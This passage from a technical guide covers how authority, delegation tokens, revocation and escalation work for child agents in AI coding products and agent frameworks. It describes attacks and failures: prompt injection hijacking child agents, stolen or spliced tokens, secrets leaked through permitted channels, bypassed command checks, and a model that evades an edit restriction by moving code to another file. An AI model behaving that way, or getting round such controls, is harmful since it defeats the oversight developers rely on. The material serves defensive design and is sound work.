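A principal scores 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, and 1/3 if it needs two. It scores 0 if it belongs to none of the coalitions that can achieve the outcome.

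The researchers' example is Codex in its "Ask for approval" setting. The main agent can achieve 318 of the 599 outcomes alone and 279 together with the user. Nobody can achieve the remaining two, which are changing a password and activating a user group. The measures are:

- System Authority: 597/599 = 0.997
- Authority Separation: (318 × 1 + 279 × 2)/597 = 1.467
- Principal Authority of the main agent: (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764
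- Principal Authority of the user: (279/2)/599 = 0.233

Codex's "Full Access" setting adds only the two missing outcomes. Its main effect is to let the agent achieve the 279 outcomes that previously required the user, so it can now achieve all 599 alone. The agent's score rises from 0.764 to 1.000 while System Authority barely changes, which is why Chen and colleagues describe Full Access as concentrating authority.

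### The authority of child agents in three products

Chen and colleagues applied the method to Codex, OpenCode (an open-source coding agent) and Gemini CLI (Google's command-line coding agent). They tested 13 configurations in all. The table gives the Principal Authority of the main agent and its children in eight of them.

| Product and setting | Main agent | Child agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, Ask for approval or Approve for me | 0.764 | 0.764 |
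| Codex, Full Access | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 0.896 | 0.896 for every type |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 0.527 | Generalist 0.527, Investigator 0.115, CLI Help 0 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 0.916 | Generalist 0.916, Investigator 0.115, CLI Help 0 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 0.121 | Investigator 0.115, CLI Help 0 |

In Codex, the child agents that the researchers examined have the same authority as their parent. They inherit its working directory, file access and approval settings. When a child needs approval, its request goes to the same reviewer that handles the parent's requests, and the parent does not have to agree.

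A child agent's role or tool list may reveal little about what it can do. OpenCode's Explore child is meant for looking through code. It has no permission to use the editor and, unlike the main agent, cannot delegate further. But it can achieve the same 537 outcomes alone as the main agent because it keeps the shell.

Some child agents have permissions that the main agent lacks. An Explore child can use OpenCode's file-reading tool on the project's .env file, where developers often keep passwords, without asking the user, while the main agent has to ask. In the Plan setting, the main agent isn't allowed to use the editor on ordinary files, but it can start a child that is. Neither difference affects the scores, because the main agent could already do the same things through the shell.

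Some of Gemini CLI's child agents hold less authority than the main agent. The Investigator can read and search files but has no shell, and it achieves 69 outcomes, for a score of 69/599 = 0.115. CLI Help can only consult documentation and achieves none of the listed outcomes. The Generalist loses the tools for delegating to other agents but keeps the shell, and it matches the main agent.

OpenCode's Plan setting removes the main agent's editor but leaves its shell, and the system can still achieve all 537 outcomes. Gemini's Plan setting removes the shell, and the number of achievable outcomes falls from 552 to 76. Whether a child has a shell, and what that shell can reach, is therefore a better guide to its authority than the number of tools it has.

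The scores come from reading the source code of particular versions and running tests in controlled environments. They count some ways to bypass a product's command checks. The researchers reported these privately to OpenAI and OpenCode in September 2026, so the scores may change if the companies fix them. The study did not include Claude Code, but its ordinary child agents inherit the shell and editing tools by default, so they would probably also score close to their parents.

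### Replicating authority and separating it

Chen and colleagues call it authority replication when a second agent is also allowed to act alone, and authority separation when the first agent needs the second's agreement to act. The fixer and the reviewer could be in either relationship.

If the reviewer has a shell and the same repository key as the fixer, either can change the payment code in the shop's main branch, which it releases from. Neither can do so alone if the repository accepts changes only from the fixer and only with the reviewer's approval.

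| Arrangement | Minimal sufficient coalitions | Fixer's score | Reviewer's score | Principals needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The fixer works without a reviewer | {fixer} | 1 | None | 1 |
| The reviewer could also make the change | {fixer} and {reviewer} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The fixer needs the reviewer's approval | {fixer, reviewer} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

Replication leaves the fixer's score at 1 because adding a second agent with the same authority doesn't reduce the first agent's authority. Separation halves the score. Each score measures an agent's capacity, not its share of a fixed total, so ten children that can each do everything alone would all score 1.

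With replication, two fixers can work on separate files, and one can take over if the other crashes. But each extra child can also misread its task or follow malicious text from a web page, and it needs nobody else's agreement for whatever it can do alone. If a Codex parent in the Ask setting starts ten children, eleven agents can each achieve the 318 outcomes that need no approval.

Separation in the three products usually comes from a reviewer, either the user or a model. In Gemini's Yolo setting, which rarely asks the user, the main agent scores 0.916. When the optional Model Review is on, a second model must approve nearly every action, and the main agent's score falls to 0.468. The system can still achieve the same 552 outcomes, but the average number of principals needed rises from 1.013 to 1.993. In the Default setting, 473 outcomes require the user, and Model Review raises the number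 of principals needed for those outcomes to three.

A reviewer may have authority of its own. In Codex's "Approve for me" setting, a model called the Guardian approves requests in the user's place. It has read-only access to files but can achieve 134 outcomes alone. Most of these only involve reading, but some change things outside ordinary files. For example, the Guardian can cancel an unfinished database transaction over a connection that is already open. It needs the main agent to achieve the 279 outcomes it reviews, so review and action remain separate for those. Counting each reviewed outcome as half gives the Guardian a score of (134 + 279/2)/599 = 0.457.

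The shop also has to apply the separation to every route by which code can go live. If the fixer is instructed to wait for the reviewer but its key lets it write to the main branch, it can still act without the reviewer. Even if the repository enforces the approval, unapproved code can go live when the deployer can release directly from the fixer's folder.

Even an enforced approval may not be an independent check. AuthorityLens counts each reviewer as a separate principal, however careful or independent it is. The same parent could start both the fixer and the reviewer, run them on the same model and write its own mistake into both briefs, and AuthorityLens would still count two principals. A required approval guarantees that another agent took part, but that agent may still miss the problem. Song's reviewers missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

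### What the scores leave out

AuthorityLens measures what participants could do, regardless of how often they do it. An agent that could delete the customer database but never has gets the same score as one that deletes it regularly. The method does not estimate how likely an agent is to make a mistake or how easily an attacker could mislead it.

The score also doesn't account for harm, because all 599 outcomes have equal weight. Suppose the shop's own list has four outcomes: reading the payment code, changing it, adding the change to the main branch and putting it live. A reviewer that can only read the code scores 1/4. A deployer whose only power is to put code live without approval also scores 1/4, although only the deployer could stop the shop from taking payments. Chen and colleagues allow for weights, so the shop could give deployment a much larger one. The shop would also have to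 list combined outcomes, such as customer data leaving the company, because one child might be able to read the data and another to send it.

For delegation, a more serious gap is that the method credits an outcome to the agent that carries it out, not the one that directs it. It counts starting a child and giving it a task as preparation. A parent that cannot deploy code but can start the deployer and write its instructions therefore scores nothing for deployment, even though it could probably get code deployed by asking the deployer. The developer should treat anything the children will do on the parent's instructions as part of the parent's authority.

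The researchers may also have missed routes. An undiscovered route could make more outcomes achievable or reduce the number of principals an outcome requires, so the reported System Authority is a lower bound and the reported number of required principals is an upper bound. An individual score could be too low or too high, because a new route might let an agent do more or show that a reviewer's approval was never necessary.

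### Does narrow authority get in the way?

A child with too little authority may fail at its task or constantly interrupt the user for approval. For example, a child assigned to fix code cannot run the tests without shell access. In an unattended run of Claude Code in Manual mode, nobody is there to approve commands, so the harness denies any that the developer has not approved in advance.

Too many approval requests can also lead people to give up on limits. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the product's defaults at the time required approval for every file write and shell command, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Some developers responded by switching off the permission checks. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network or host access breaks the isolation.

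Anthropic also found that users accept 93% of manual prompts. Two explanations are possible, and neither favours adding more prompts. Most of the requests may have been harmless, in which case the prompts mainly slow users down. Or people may approve without reading, and then the 279 outcomes in Codex that require the user are checked less strictly than the scores indicate.

This is a stronger objection to frequent prompts than to narrow authority. Taking away a tool that a child does not need causes no failures or requests. A sandbox can also let a child work freely inside a boundary. The user is required for 47% of the achievable outcomes in Codex's Ask setting, which confines commands to a sandbox, and for 86% in Gemini's Default setting, which the researchers tested without one. The sandbox could explain the gap, but the products differ in other ways, and the percentages count kinds of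 outcome rather than the prompts a user would see in a day.

A model can also take over most approvals. In Gemini's Yolo setting with Model Review, nearly every outcome needs a second participant, but only seven need the user. Claude Code's auto mode takes a similar approach, though Anthropic warns that it does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations. Chen and colleagues did not measure how narrower authority affects task success, so developers have to judge how much authority each child needs and give it a way to request more if they misjudge.

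In the payment upgrade, the researcher needs tools to read files and the library's website, but no shell. The fixer needs a shell to run the tests and editing tools to correct the code. It can use both without permission prompts inside a sandbox that contains the code and a test server but no deployment key.

The reviewer could read the fixer's test results or run the tests itself in a separate copy of the repository. Claude Code can create that copy and refuse commands that would run in the main one, but these checks are narrower than a sandbox, so the reviewer's shell should also run in a sandbox. The deployer needs only the key and a single release command, and the server should require the developer's approval each time the deployer runs that command.

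## How a child proves whose authority it acts under

A harness can check a child's tool calls against the settings it started the child with, but another company's service doesn't have those settings. Suppose the fixer needs to try its new code on the payment provider's test system, which accepts pretend charges. When a request for a test charge arrives, the provider has to establish which agent sent it, whom that agent is acting for, and what that person has allowed it to do.

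A valid credential may only partly prove whose authority a child acts under. The review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) separates authentication, which establishes who sent a request, from authorization, which decides whether the sender may do what it asks. A provider can be certain that a request came from the fixer and still not know whether the developer agreed to it.

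### What a shared credential hides

The easiest arrangement is to let the fixer use the developer's own key. The provider then sees only the developer, and the shop loses several things:

- Attribution: the provider's log can't show which agent issued a mistaken refund.
- Limits: the fixer can do whatever the developer can, including charging real cards.
- Separate revocation: cancelling the key to stop the fixer also stops the parent, the reviewer and the developer's own tools.
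- Protection from theft: anyone who copies the key can use it from another machine.

Sharing the parent's key instead reduces the damage if the parent has less authority than the developer, but the provider still can't tell the fixer from its parent or cut off the fixer without also cutting off the parent. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) therefore requires each agent to have its own identity and to act under a user's delegation without impersonating the user.

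Popular software for building agents leaves it to the developer to provide proof of whose authority a child acts under. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) looked for eight protections in the default settings of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found none. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, and inspected the code of the other two. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) did somewhat better, because its authorization rules tie each token to one server, so it doesn't work at another.

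Many MCP servers don't apply those rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live remote servers, which found that over 40% offered tools with no authentication. Zhou's team also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, the system MCP builds on, and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

### Recording the chain with token exchange

OAuth is a family of standards that lets a program act for a user at another company's service without the user's password. An authorization server trusted by the service issues the program an access token that lists what the program may do and when the permission ends. Token Exchange, an extension the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020, lets a program trade one token for another that names a new acting party.

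In the payment upgrade, the developer signs in and receives a token. The harness sends that token and proof of the parent's identity to the authorization server, which returns a token for the parent. When the parent delegates, the harness makes a second exchange to get a token for the fixer. If the harness requests less authority each time, the three tokens could contain the following.

| Field | Developer's token | Parent's token | Fixer's token |
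| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject (whose authority) | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Actor (who is acting now) | None | Parent | Fixer |
| Earlier actor | None | None | Parent |
| Audience (where it works) | Payment provider | Payment provider | Payment provider |
| Scope (what it allows) | Customer records, test charges, real charges, refunds | Customer records, test charges | Test charges |
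| Expiry | 18:00 | 17:00 | 15:30 |

At 14:50 the fixer requests a test charge. The provider checks that the authorization server issued the token, that the token is meant for this provider and has not expired, and that its scope covers test charges. A refund request would fail the scope check. The provider can also apply its own rules about the current actor. If everything passes, it can log both the developer and the fixer.

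The scope shrinks in this example only because the harness requested a narrower one and the server granted it. Muruaga points out in *Bounded Agents* (2026) that recording a chain of delegation doesn't limit it. Token Exchange has a field for who may act on behalf of whom, but it doesn't require the server to narrow the scope at each step. A careless harness could request the parent's full scope for the fixer and receive it.

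Under Token Exchange, the record of earlier actors is also "informational only", according to *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026). The provider can log that the fixer's token came through the parent, but isn't supposed to base its decision on that.

The recorded chain could even be false. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* describes an attacker who combines steps from two genuine tokens into a chain that never happened. This is possible because the steps aren't individually signed. When the authorization server signs the finished token, the fixer can't simply edit its copy, so the attacker would have to get a server to build a new token from the mismatched steps.

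### A token that each holder can only narrow

A capability token contains its own limits, and whoever holds it can add more limits before passing it on. Macaroons, a 2014 design, do this with an HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a text. Nobody can compute the right code without the key or recover the key from the code.

Suppose the payment provider has a secret key K. It writes the developer's permissions as a text, t₀, and computes a code from it. Each later holder adds a restriction and computes a new code, using the previous code as the key:

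s₀ = HMAC(K, t₀)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, t₁)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, t₂)

| Step | Text added | Code the holder receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider to developer | t₀: customer records, test charges, real charges and refunds, until 18:00 | s₀ |
| Developer to parent | t₁: customer records and test charges only, until 17:00 | s₁ |
| Parent to fixer | t₂: test charges only, at most 20, until 15:30 | s₂ |

The fixer receives all three texts but only the last code. When it sends a request, the provider:

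1. starts from K and recomputes the codes in order;
2. compares the result with the s₂ that the fixer sent;
3. checks the request against every text, including its own count of the fixer's earlier charges.

The fixer can't regain access to customer records by deleting t₂, because the shorter token needs s₁, which the fixer can't compute from s₂. It can still add a fourth text, such as "at most 5", and pass the result to a child of its own. Nobody needs to contact the provider until somebody makes a request.

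Macaroons work well when the same company issues and checks them. When several companies are involved, every service that checks a macaroon must hold the key that creates it, so each service could also issue new ones (*Agent Delegation Chain*, 2026). Public-key signatures avoid this problem because a private key signs the token and a public key checks it. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a format in which an agent derives a child's token offline, and any service with the original issuer's public key can check the whole chain.

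When Niyikiza presented this format on an IETF mailing list, a reviewer, Neil (2026), objected that the parent's wider token stays valid after the child's token exists. As far as he could tell, only the last token in the chain was tied to its holder, so an agent further down could present one of the wider tokens as its own. The macaroon above avoids this problem because the fixer never receives s₁, but anyone who steals s₂ can still use it.

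The usual defence against token theft is to bind each token to a private key. With DPoP or mutual TLS, two OAuth extensions, the sender proves that it has the right key, so a copied token is useless without that key. SPIFFE, a system for identifying running programs, can supply such keys and replace them automatically. But children that run inside one program may share its identity, and a token bound to the program then works for any of them. To tell them apart, the harness has to give each child a separate key. It should also keep the key out of the child's context, where malicious text could cause the model to reveal it.

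### Combining the mechanisms

Dantuluri and Sundi test whether security holds when an attacker controls everything an agent's model produces. They set five goals and rate nine existing mechanisms against eight detailed requirements. The table below groups the most relevant ratings under each goal.

| Goal | Mechanisms that can fully provide it | Mechanisms that partly provide it |
| --- | --- | --- |
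| A hijacked agent can't exceed its grant | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit, if a program outside the model does the checking | MCP authorization |
| Each delegation can only narrow authority | Macaroons, Biscuit | OAuth 2.1, Token Exchange |
| A stolen credential doesn't work elsewhere | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP | Macaroons, Biscuit, MCP authorization |
| Someone can promptly revoke a compromised agent's authority | None | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE, macaroons, Biscuit |
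| Every privileged action traces back to a delegation chain | Token Exchange, macaroons and Biscuit for the chain; none for a complete log | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1 and MCP authorization for both |

OpenID Connect is a standard for signing people in, and Biscuit is a capability token that uses public-key signatures. The ratings are the researchers' own reading of the specifications. They rate MCP differently in two places on key rotation, revocation and logging, so its row is uncertain. Even so, the main gap is that no mechanism covers all five goals and none fully provides prompt revocation.

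The paper's solution is a broker, a program between the agents and their tools. Each agent identifies itself to the broker with its own key. When a parent delegates, the broker issues the child a new short-lived token that has narrower permissions and is bound to the child's key. Every tool call passes through the broker, which checks the token and records the delegation chain. Revoking a token also cancels the tokens that were issued from it.

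The researchers compared the broker with a system they built to imitate common practice, in which every agent shares one broad key and the model decides what is allowed. They tried four attacks: misleading an agent into misusing its authority, replaying a stolen token, using malicious text to gain extra permissions, and taking over a child. All four succeeded against the shared-key system and failed against the broker. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens.

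In 2,000 simulated delegations, a hijacked child with the shared key could perform all 8,100 actions in the environment. With the broker, it could perform 1.5 on average. That average depends on how small the simulated tasks were, but in any environment with the broker, the number of actions a hijacked child can perform depends on its task and doesn't grow with the size of the company's systems. On a laptop, each check took about 2.6 microseconds and each new token about 5.4.

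The tests used a broker of about 160 lines, with no live model and no connection to the frameworks that the paper examined. The code is not public, and the researchers work for a company that sells a product built on the same principles. The result for misled agents is also limited, because by the paper's definition such an agent has the authority it uses. A broker can therefore stop it only when the attacker wants something outside the grant. For example, if the fixer may make 20 test charges, malicious text can still make it waste all 20.

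One test succeeded against the broker, as the researchers had expected, because an attacker who could present the victim's identity could use the victim's stolen token. Binding a token to a child therefore protects the token only as well as the system that identifies the child prevents impersonation.

### Checking a whole chain

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, built a system that issues a separate signed token for each approved action. A child's token τ′ can come from its parent's token τ only if:

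a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d

Here, *a* is the action, *r* the resource it applies to, *b* the number of calls allowed, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further delegations allowed. The action and resource can't change, so a parent gives its child less authority by passing on fewer tokens. Because *d* falls at each step, every chain eventually ends.

Before a call reaches a tool, a gateway follows the chain from the child's token back to the original one. At every step it checks the signature, compares the token's limits with a record of the parent's limits at the time of delegation, and looks for a revocation. It then checks that AgentCap's policy engine signed the original token. The gateway repeats all these checks for every call.

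Checking a three-level chain took a median of 151.4 microseconds over 10,000 runs. That is far longer than a check in Dantuluri and Sundi's system, but the two systems use different kinds of signature and the papers measured them separately. Both times are negligible compared with a model call, which takes hundreds of milliseconds or more.

The paper's direct evidence on delegation comes from controlled scenarios, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. The paper's larger tests cover attacks on an agent's tool calls in general. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data, AgentCap lowered the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 33.23% to zero. Without attacks, the same model completed 7.2 percentage points fewer tasks with AgentCap, because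 AgentCap refused some legitimate calls.

AgentCap's tokens work only within one session. This suits the fixer, but the watcher would need fresh authorization every month even though its definition and notes stay the same.

### Taking authority back

Suppose the developer cancels the upgrade at 14:55. The fixer may not have received the message, and its token is valid until 15:30. Revoking only the parent's token won't stop the fixer if the provider checks only the fixer's token.

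When someone revokes a grant, *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) also revokes every grant that came from it, and before each action it checks that the whole chain is still active. The researchers tested this on five office workflows by cancelling the main task and then having a child attempt an action that the task had originally required. DelegateGuard blocked all five actions, while a fixed list of approved destinations allowed them because the destinations were still on the list.

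Cascading revocation conflicts with checking tokens offline. A service that verifies a chain without contacting anyone cannot learn of a cancellation, so in this example it would accept the fixer's token for another 35 minutes. The shop can shorten the token's life, which means issuing new tokens more often, or require a check with a central service before each action. If that central service is unavailable, the provider must either refuse legitimate work, which is safer for the deployer, or risk allowing an action that the developer has cancelled.

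### Authority granted and authority usable now

Revoking the fixer's grant is drastic when the shop only suspects a problem. Suppose the parent has just opened a web page with hidden instructions. The fixer's token is still valid, but its task message might now come from an attacker. The developer may want to pause the fixer's riskier actions without revoking its grant.

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, separate D, the most that an agent may do under its chain of delegation, from E(t), what it may do at time t. The rule connecting them is:

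E(t) ⊆ D

An agent's usable authority can shrink and recover, but it can't exceed the original grant. Before each action, the system checks the current condition of the agent and of any agents above it that matter for that action. For example, the policy might treat the parent's condition as relevant to making test charges but not to viewing them. For a fixer with permission to do both, the results would be as follows.

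| Situation | View test charges | Make test charges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every agent is in normal condition | Allowed | Allowed |
| The parent may be compromised | Allowed | Denied |
| The parent's status is missing or out of date | Allowed | Denied |
| The fixer has read suspicious text, and the policy isolates its branch | Depends on the policy | Denied |
| An agent in an unrelated branch may be compromised | Allowed | Allowed |

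A warning can also pass from child to parent. If the fixer reads something malicious, the parent may lose authority over work that depends on the fixer's report, while its other work continues.

Agent-ZTA is a theoretical model with no experiments to support it. It also relies on something outside the model to detect the compromise, so late or mistaken reports would make it permit dangerous actions or refuse useful ones.

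AgentCap includes a simpler working version. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every suspicious event multiplies it by 0.7. Three in a row lower the score to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. In the default configuration, the agent loses permission to change things after the second event and all its authority after the third. Each normal action closes only 1% of the gap between the current score and the maximum of 1. Refused requests count as suspicious, so a fixer with an incomplete list of permissions could lose all its authority after three honest attempts to do its job.

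### Leaks through a permitted channel

Suppose the fixer finds a bug in the payment library and has permission to report it on the maintainers' public website. Even if its token names the fixer, expires in ten minutes and allows only one post, the fixer could still include the shop's secret keys in the report.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for any system that decides without considering the content or quantity of what an agent sends. Such a system can check who is acting, for what purpose, with which kind of data, through which operation, to which destination and under which chain. But a harmless bug report and one containing a secret can match on all of these. A system that permits the first must also permit the second, and anyone who reads the website can then read the secret.

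The same weakness appeared in tests with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers ran it through the five office workflows, with malicious instructions in 45 of the 90 runs. Without protection, 38 of the 45 attacked runs leaked data. With DelegateGuard, nine did, all in a code-review task where the child had permission to post public comments. All 45 runs without an attack finished their tasks. In three more workflows with publicly visible destinations, 36 of 84 attacks leaked data.

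The shop can close the channel if the fixer doesn't need to post on the website. The developer should then withhold that permission and let the fixer put its bug report in its final message to the parent. Permissions added for convenience can undo the rest of the design. In another test, adding one unnecessary outside address to the original grant let 30 of 45 attacks succeed, although the enforcement software had not changed.

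Muruaga's system adds a rule about combinations of actions. It records what every agent in the session has done and can block messages to outside recipients once any agent has read confidential data. A parent therefore can't avoid the rule by reading the data itself and having a child send it. If several children work at once, the system has to approve their actions one at a time. Otherwise, one child could read the data and another could send it before the system recorded either action.

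Muruaga tested this by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into 609 AgentDojo runs, so that the results didn't depend on how easily a model is fooled. The system reduced the success rate of attempts to send data out from between 75% and 100%, depending on the area of work, to zero. For attempts to delete things, the rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0%. In separate tests with attacks, the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve blocked actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

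The protection depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%. An attacker can also split the actions across two sessions. This is easier if the child keeps notes between sessions, because it can save the data in one and send it in the next. Some jobs also need a forbidden combination, such as reading private code and posting a public review. A child can't do such a job under the rule, and an exception makes data theft possible again.

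Those jobs need a check on the content. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend explicitly deciding which data may leave (declassification) and using a program to inspect outgoing messages. Inspection alone blocked too much in their tests. A monitor that blocked every message containing a planted secret prevented all leaks, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate messages because these had to carry the same kind of data to the user or to an internal record.

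Before the bug report goes out, the shop could have a separate program search it for keys and customer details, and have the developer approve the exact wording. Confidentiality labels should come from the systems that store the data, because a hijacked fixer could describe customer records as ordinary log output.

### Standards, drafts and prototypes in late 2026

The mechanisms in this section range from IETF standards, which have been through public review, to individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after about six months unless renewed.

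| Status in October 2026 | Mechanisms |
| --- | --- |
| Published IETF standards | Token Exchange (2020), mutual TLS for OAuth (2020), DPoP (2023) |
| Published specifications and designs from elsewhere | OpenID Connect, SPIFFE, MCP authorization, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Drafts that an IETF working group has adopted | OAuth 2.1, Transaction Tokens |
| Individual drafts | Niyikiza's narrowing tokens, Prasad and colleagues' actor chains, several similar proposals |
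| Research prototypes | Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, AgentCap, DelegateGuard, Muruaga's system |
| Model on paper | Agent-ZTA |

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) is the draft closest to completion among those that deal with chains of calls. The working group had reached consensus on it by August 2026 and planned to submit it for IETF approval in December. The tokens carry the identities of the user and the calling program through a series of services, but only within one organization's trusted systems. They could help the shop's own services recognise the fixer, but not those of the payment provider. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), an individual draft, would add separate fields for the agent that acts and the person or system that started it. *Implementation Status of OAuth Identity Chaining and Transaction Tokens* (Agnihotri, 2026) reports that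 an open-source implementation of the basic tokens already exists.

Several individual drafts propose repairs to the chain in Token Exchange. Prasad and colleagues define six ways to preserve and check it, which differ in how much of the chain each service can see. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a verifiable record of each delegation, but was due to expire on 18 September. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) has the receiving service reject a chain if any link grants more authority than the one before it. *Agent Delegation Chain* addresses the same problem as Niyikiza's draft and states an intention to converge with it.

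Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents from different companies give each other tasks. It relies on OAuth and has no standard structure for delegation chains, according to *INTERSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

If the payment provider supports Token Exchange and DPoP, the shop can give the fixer a token that identifies the fixer, expires quickly and works only with the fixer's key. The shop has to build the other protections itself, in a gateway that narrows each grant, checks the full delegation chain and cancels a child's authority when its parent's is cancelled. The provider has no standard way to verify that the gateway did any of this, so it has to trust the shop for everything except the final token.

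## When a child agent should go back to its parent

Suppose the fixer has updated thirteen of the fourteen calls that the new payment library breaks. The last one is in the refund code, which the developer said must not change. The fixer has a tool that can edit the file, but the developer has not agreed to the change. The fixer can escalate to its parent, to a more authorised agent or to a person, and the right choice depends on what it lacks.

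### Information, competence and authority

A child agent lacks information if it could do the work correctly once given a missing fact. It lacks competence if it has the facts and the permission but will probably get the answer wrong. It lacks authority if it has the information and competence to act, but nobody entitled to allow the action has allowed it.

| What the fixer lacks | Situation | Who can help | Useful reply |
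| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | The new library separates temporary declines from permanent ones, and the fixer doesn't know whether the shop wants to retry the temporary ones | The parent, if the developer has told it; otherwise the developer | The missing fact |
| Competence | A test still charges a card twice after four attempts to fix it | A stronger model or an experienced engineer | A solution, or someone to take over |
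| Authority | The last broken call is in the refund code | The developer | Permission for that edit, or a refusal |

Sending a request to the wrong place can do harm. A stronger model that receives the refund problem might move the call into another file, which would follow the wording of the restriction but defeat its purpose. If a fixer can't find a bug, permission to edit more files won't help, and the fixer could break more files.

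A parent is not always the right agent to take over difficult work from its child. In Claude Code, a child runs by default on the same model as its parent, so the parent may know more about the job without being any better at it. But Nous Research suggests running Hermes with an expensive model as the parent and cheap models as the children, which makes the parent the obvious choice.

Some of these gaps are also easier to notice than others. A harness can detect missing authority when a tool call breaks one of its rules, but not when the call breaks a restriction stated only in the conversation. Repeated test failures suggest missing competence. Missing information can leave no trace, because a fixer that was never told about the refund restriction has no reason to ask about it. Escalation therefore can't make up for a task message that leaves out something important.

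### Routes upward in Claude Code

Claude Code handles questions and permissions separately. The main conversation has a tool for asking the user questions, which Claude Code removes from every child that is not a fork, even if the child's definition lists it. A fork of the main conversation keeps the tool, but a fork of an ordinary child lacks it because its parent has none to pass on.

An ordinary child can still ask its parent a question. Background children keep the tool for messaging other agents, so the fixer can write to the agent that started it. It can also end its run and put the question in its report, and the parent can then resume it with the answer. The parent can't resume the built-in Explore and Plan agents, so it has to start another child after one of them asks a question. The user can also open a running child's transcript and type an answer there, so the parent doesn't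 reword it.

Permission requests bypass the parent's model. When a background child reaches a tool call that needs the user's permission, Claude Code shows the prompt in the user's main session and names the child. The user can approve the call or press Escape, which denies that call and lets the child continue. The permission mode that the child inherited may already determine whether the call is allowed, in which case no prompt appears.

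Anthropic does not let a message from one agent to another count as the user's approval of a pending permission prompt, or change a child's permission settings or configuration.

These limits leave a gap in the refund case. If the parent writes "the developer says you may edit the refund code", the fixer will probably edit it, because the restriction was only a written instruction and Claude Code has no rule to check. The developer can close the gap with a permission rule that requires the user's approval for edits to those files, regardless of what the parent writes.

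### Routes upward in Hermes

The main agent in Hermes has a tool called "clarify" for asking the user questions, and Hermes removes it from every child. Nous Research's *Delegation & Parallel Work* therefore advises users not to delegate tasks that need user interaction.

Hermes instructs each child to finish with a structured summary that includes any issues it met. The fixer would raise the refund question in that summary. The parent can also send guidance to a running child, but only if it notices that the child needs it, so Hermes keeps a live log of each child's work that the parent can read.

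The parent can make questions harder to overlook by requiring the child's answer to follow a fixed format. If the answer doesn't fit, Hermes sends the child the errors and gives it one chance to correct them. If the second attempt also fails, Hermes keeps the text and marks it as unvalidated. The shop's format could require a list of unresolved questions, although a child could still leave it empty.

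A turn limit can force a child agent to return to its parent. In Hermes, the default limit is 250 turns. A child that reaches the limit returns with a flag that its work is incomplete, so the parent can distinguish it from a child that completed the task.

### What a child can do with an ambiguous task

Suppose the fixer's brief is to "handle declined cards correctly", and the fixer can't ask the user whether to retry temporary declines. It has several options:

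- It can look for the answer in the existing code, the tests or the project's instruction files.
- It can finish the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer.
- It can choose the interpretation that is easier to reverse, and state the assumption in its report.
- It can stop and return the question with the work it has done so far.

Whether the fixer should go back to its parent depends on how much harm a wrong guess could do. If it needs a name for a new function, it should pick one and continue. Retrying declined cards is riskier because it could charge a customer twice. Leaving retries out is the better temporary choice, since the customer sees an error and can try again, but the fixer should mention the omission in its report. If the report contains only "all tests pass", the parent won't know about the decision.

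Whether a child should stop to ask also depends on how much extra work stopping creates. A Claude Code child resumes with its history, so a question may take only one more exchange with the parent. If the parent has to start a new child instead, that child must reread the files or rely on the first child's account of them. A child that can't resume should therefore finish whatever it can, then return all its questions together.

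The parent has to decide whether it can answer the child's question. If the developer has already explained the retry policy, for example, the parent can pass that explanation on. If not, the parent should ask the developer instead of inventing a policy. When the parent is itself an ordinary child in Claude Code, it has no question tool, so it has to pass the question to its own parent. Each agent along the way should forward the original wording, to avoid the game of telephone that Yan described.

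### Escalation as an operation

A final report that contains a question is a makeshift form of escalation, because the child has to end its run in order to ask. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a dedicated operation called Escalate. It takes the agent's current state, the context of the request and the authority that should decide, and it works as follows:

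1. The control system suspends the agent and saves its state.
2. It registers the request as pending.
3. It notifies the chosen authority, which may be a person, a more authorised agent or an automated workflow.
4. When the answer arrives, it applies the answer to the saved state and the agent continues.

In Tallam's examples, the control system, not the agent, starts the escalation. If a plan exceeds the risk limit for the user who requested the work, the system might send a summary of the plan to a human approver. This protects against an agent that doesn't detect that it should request approval.

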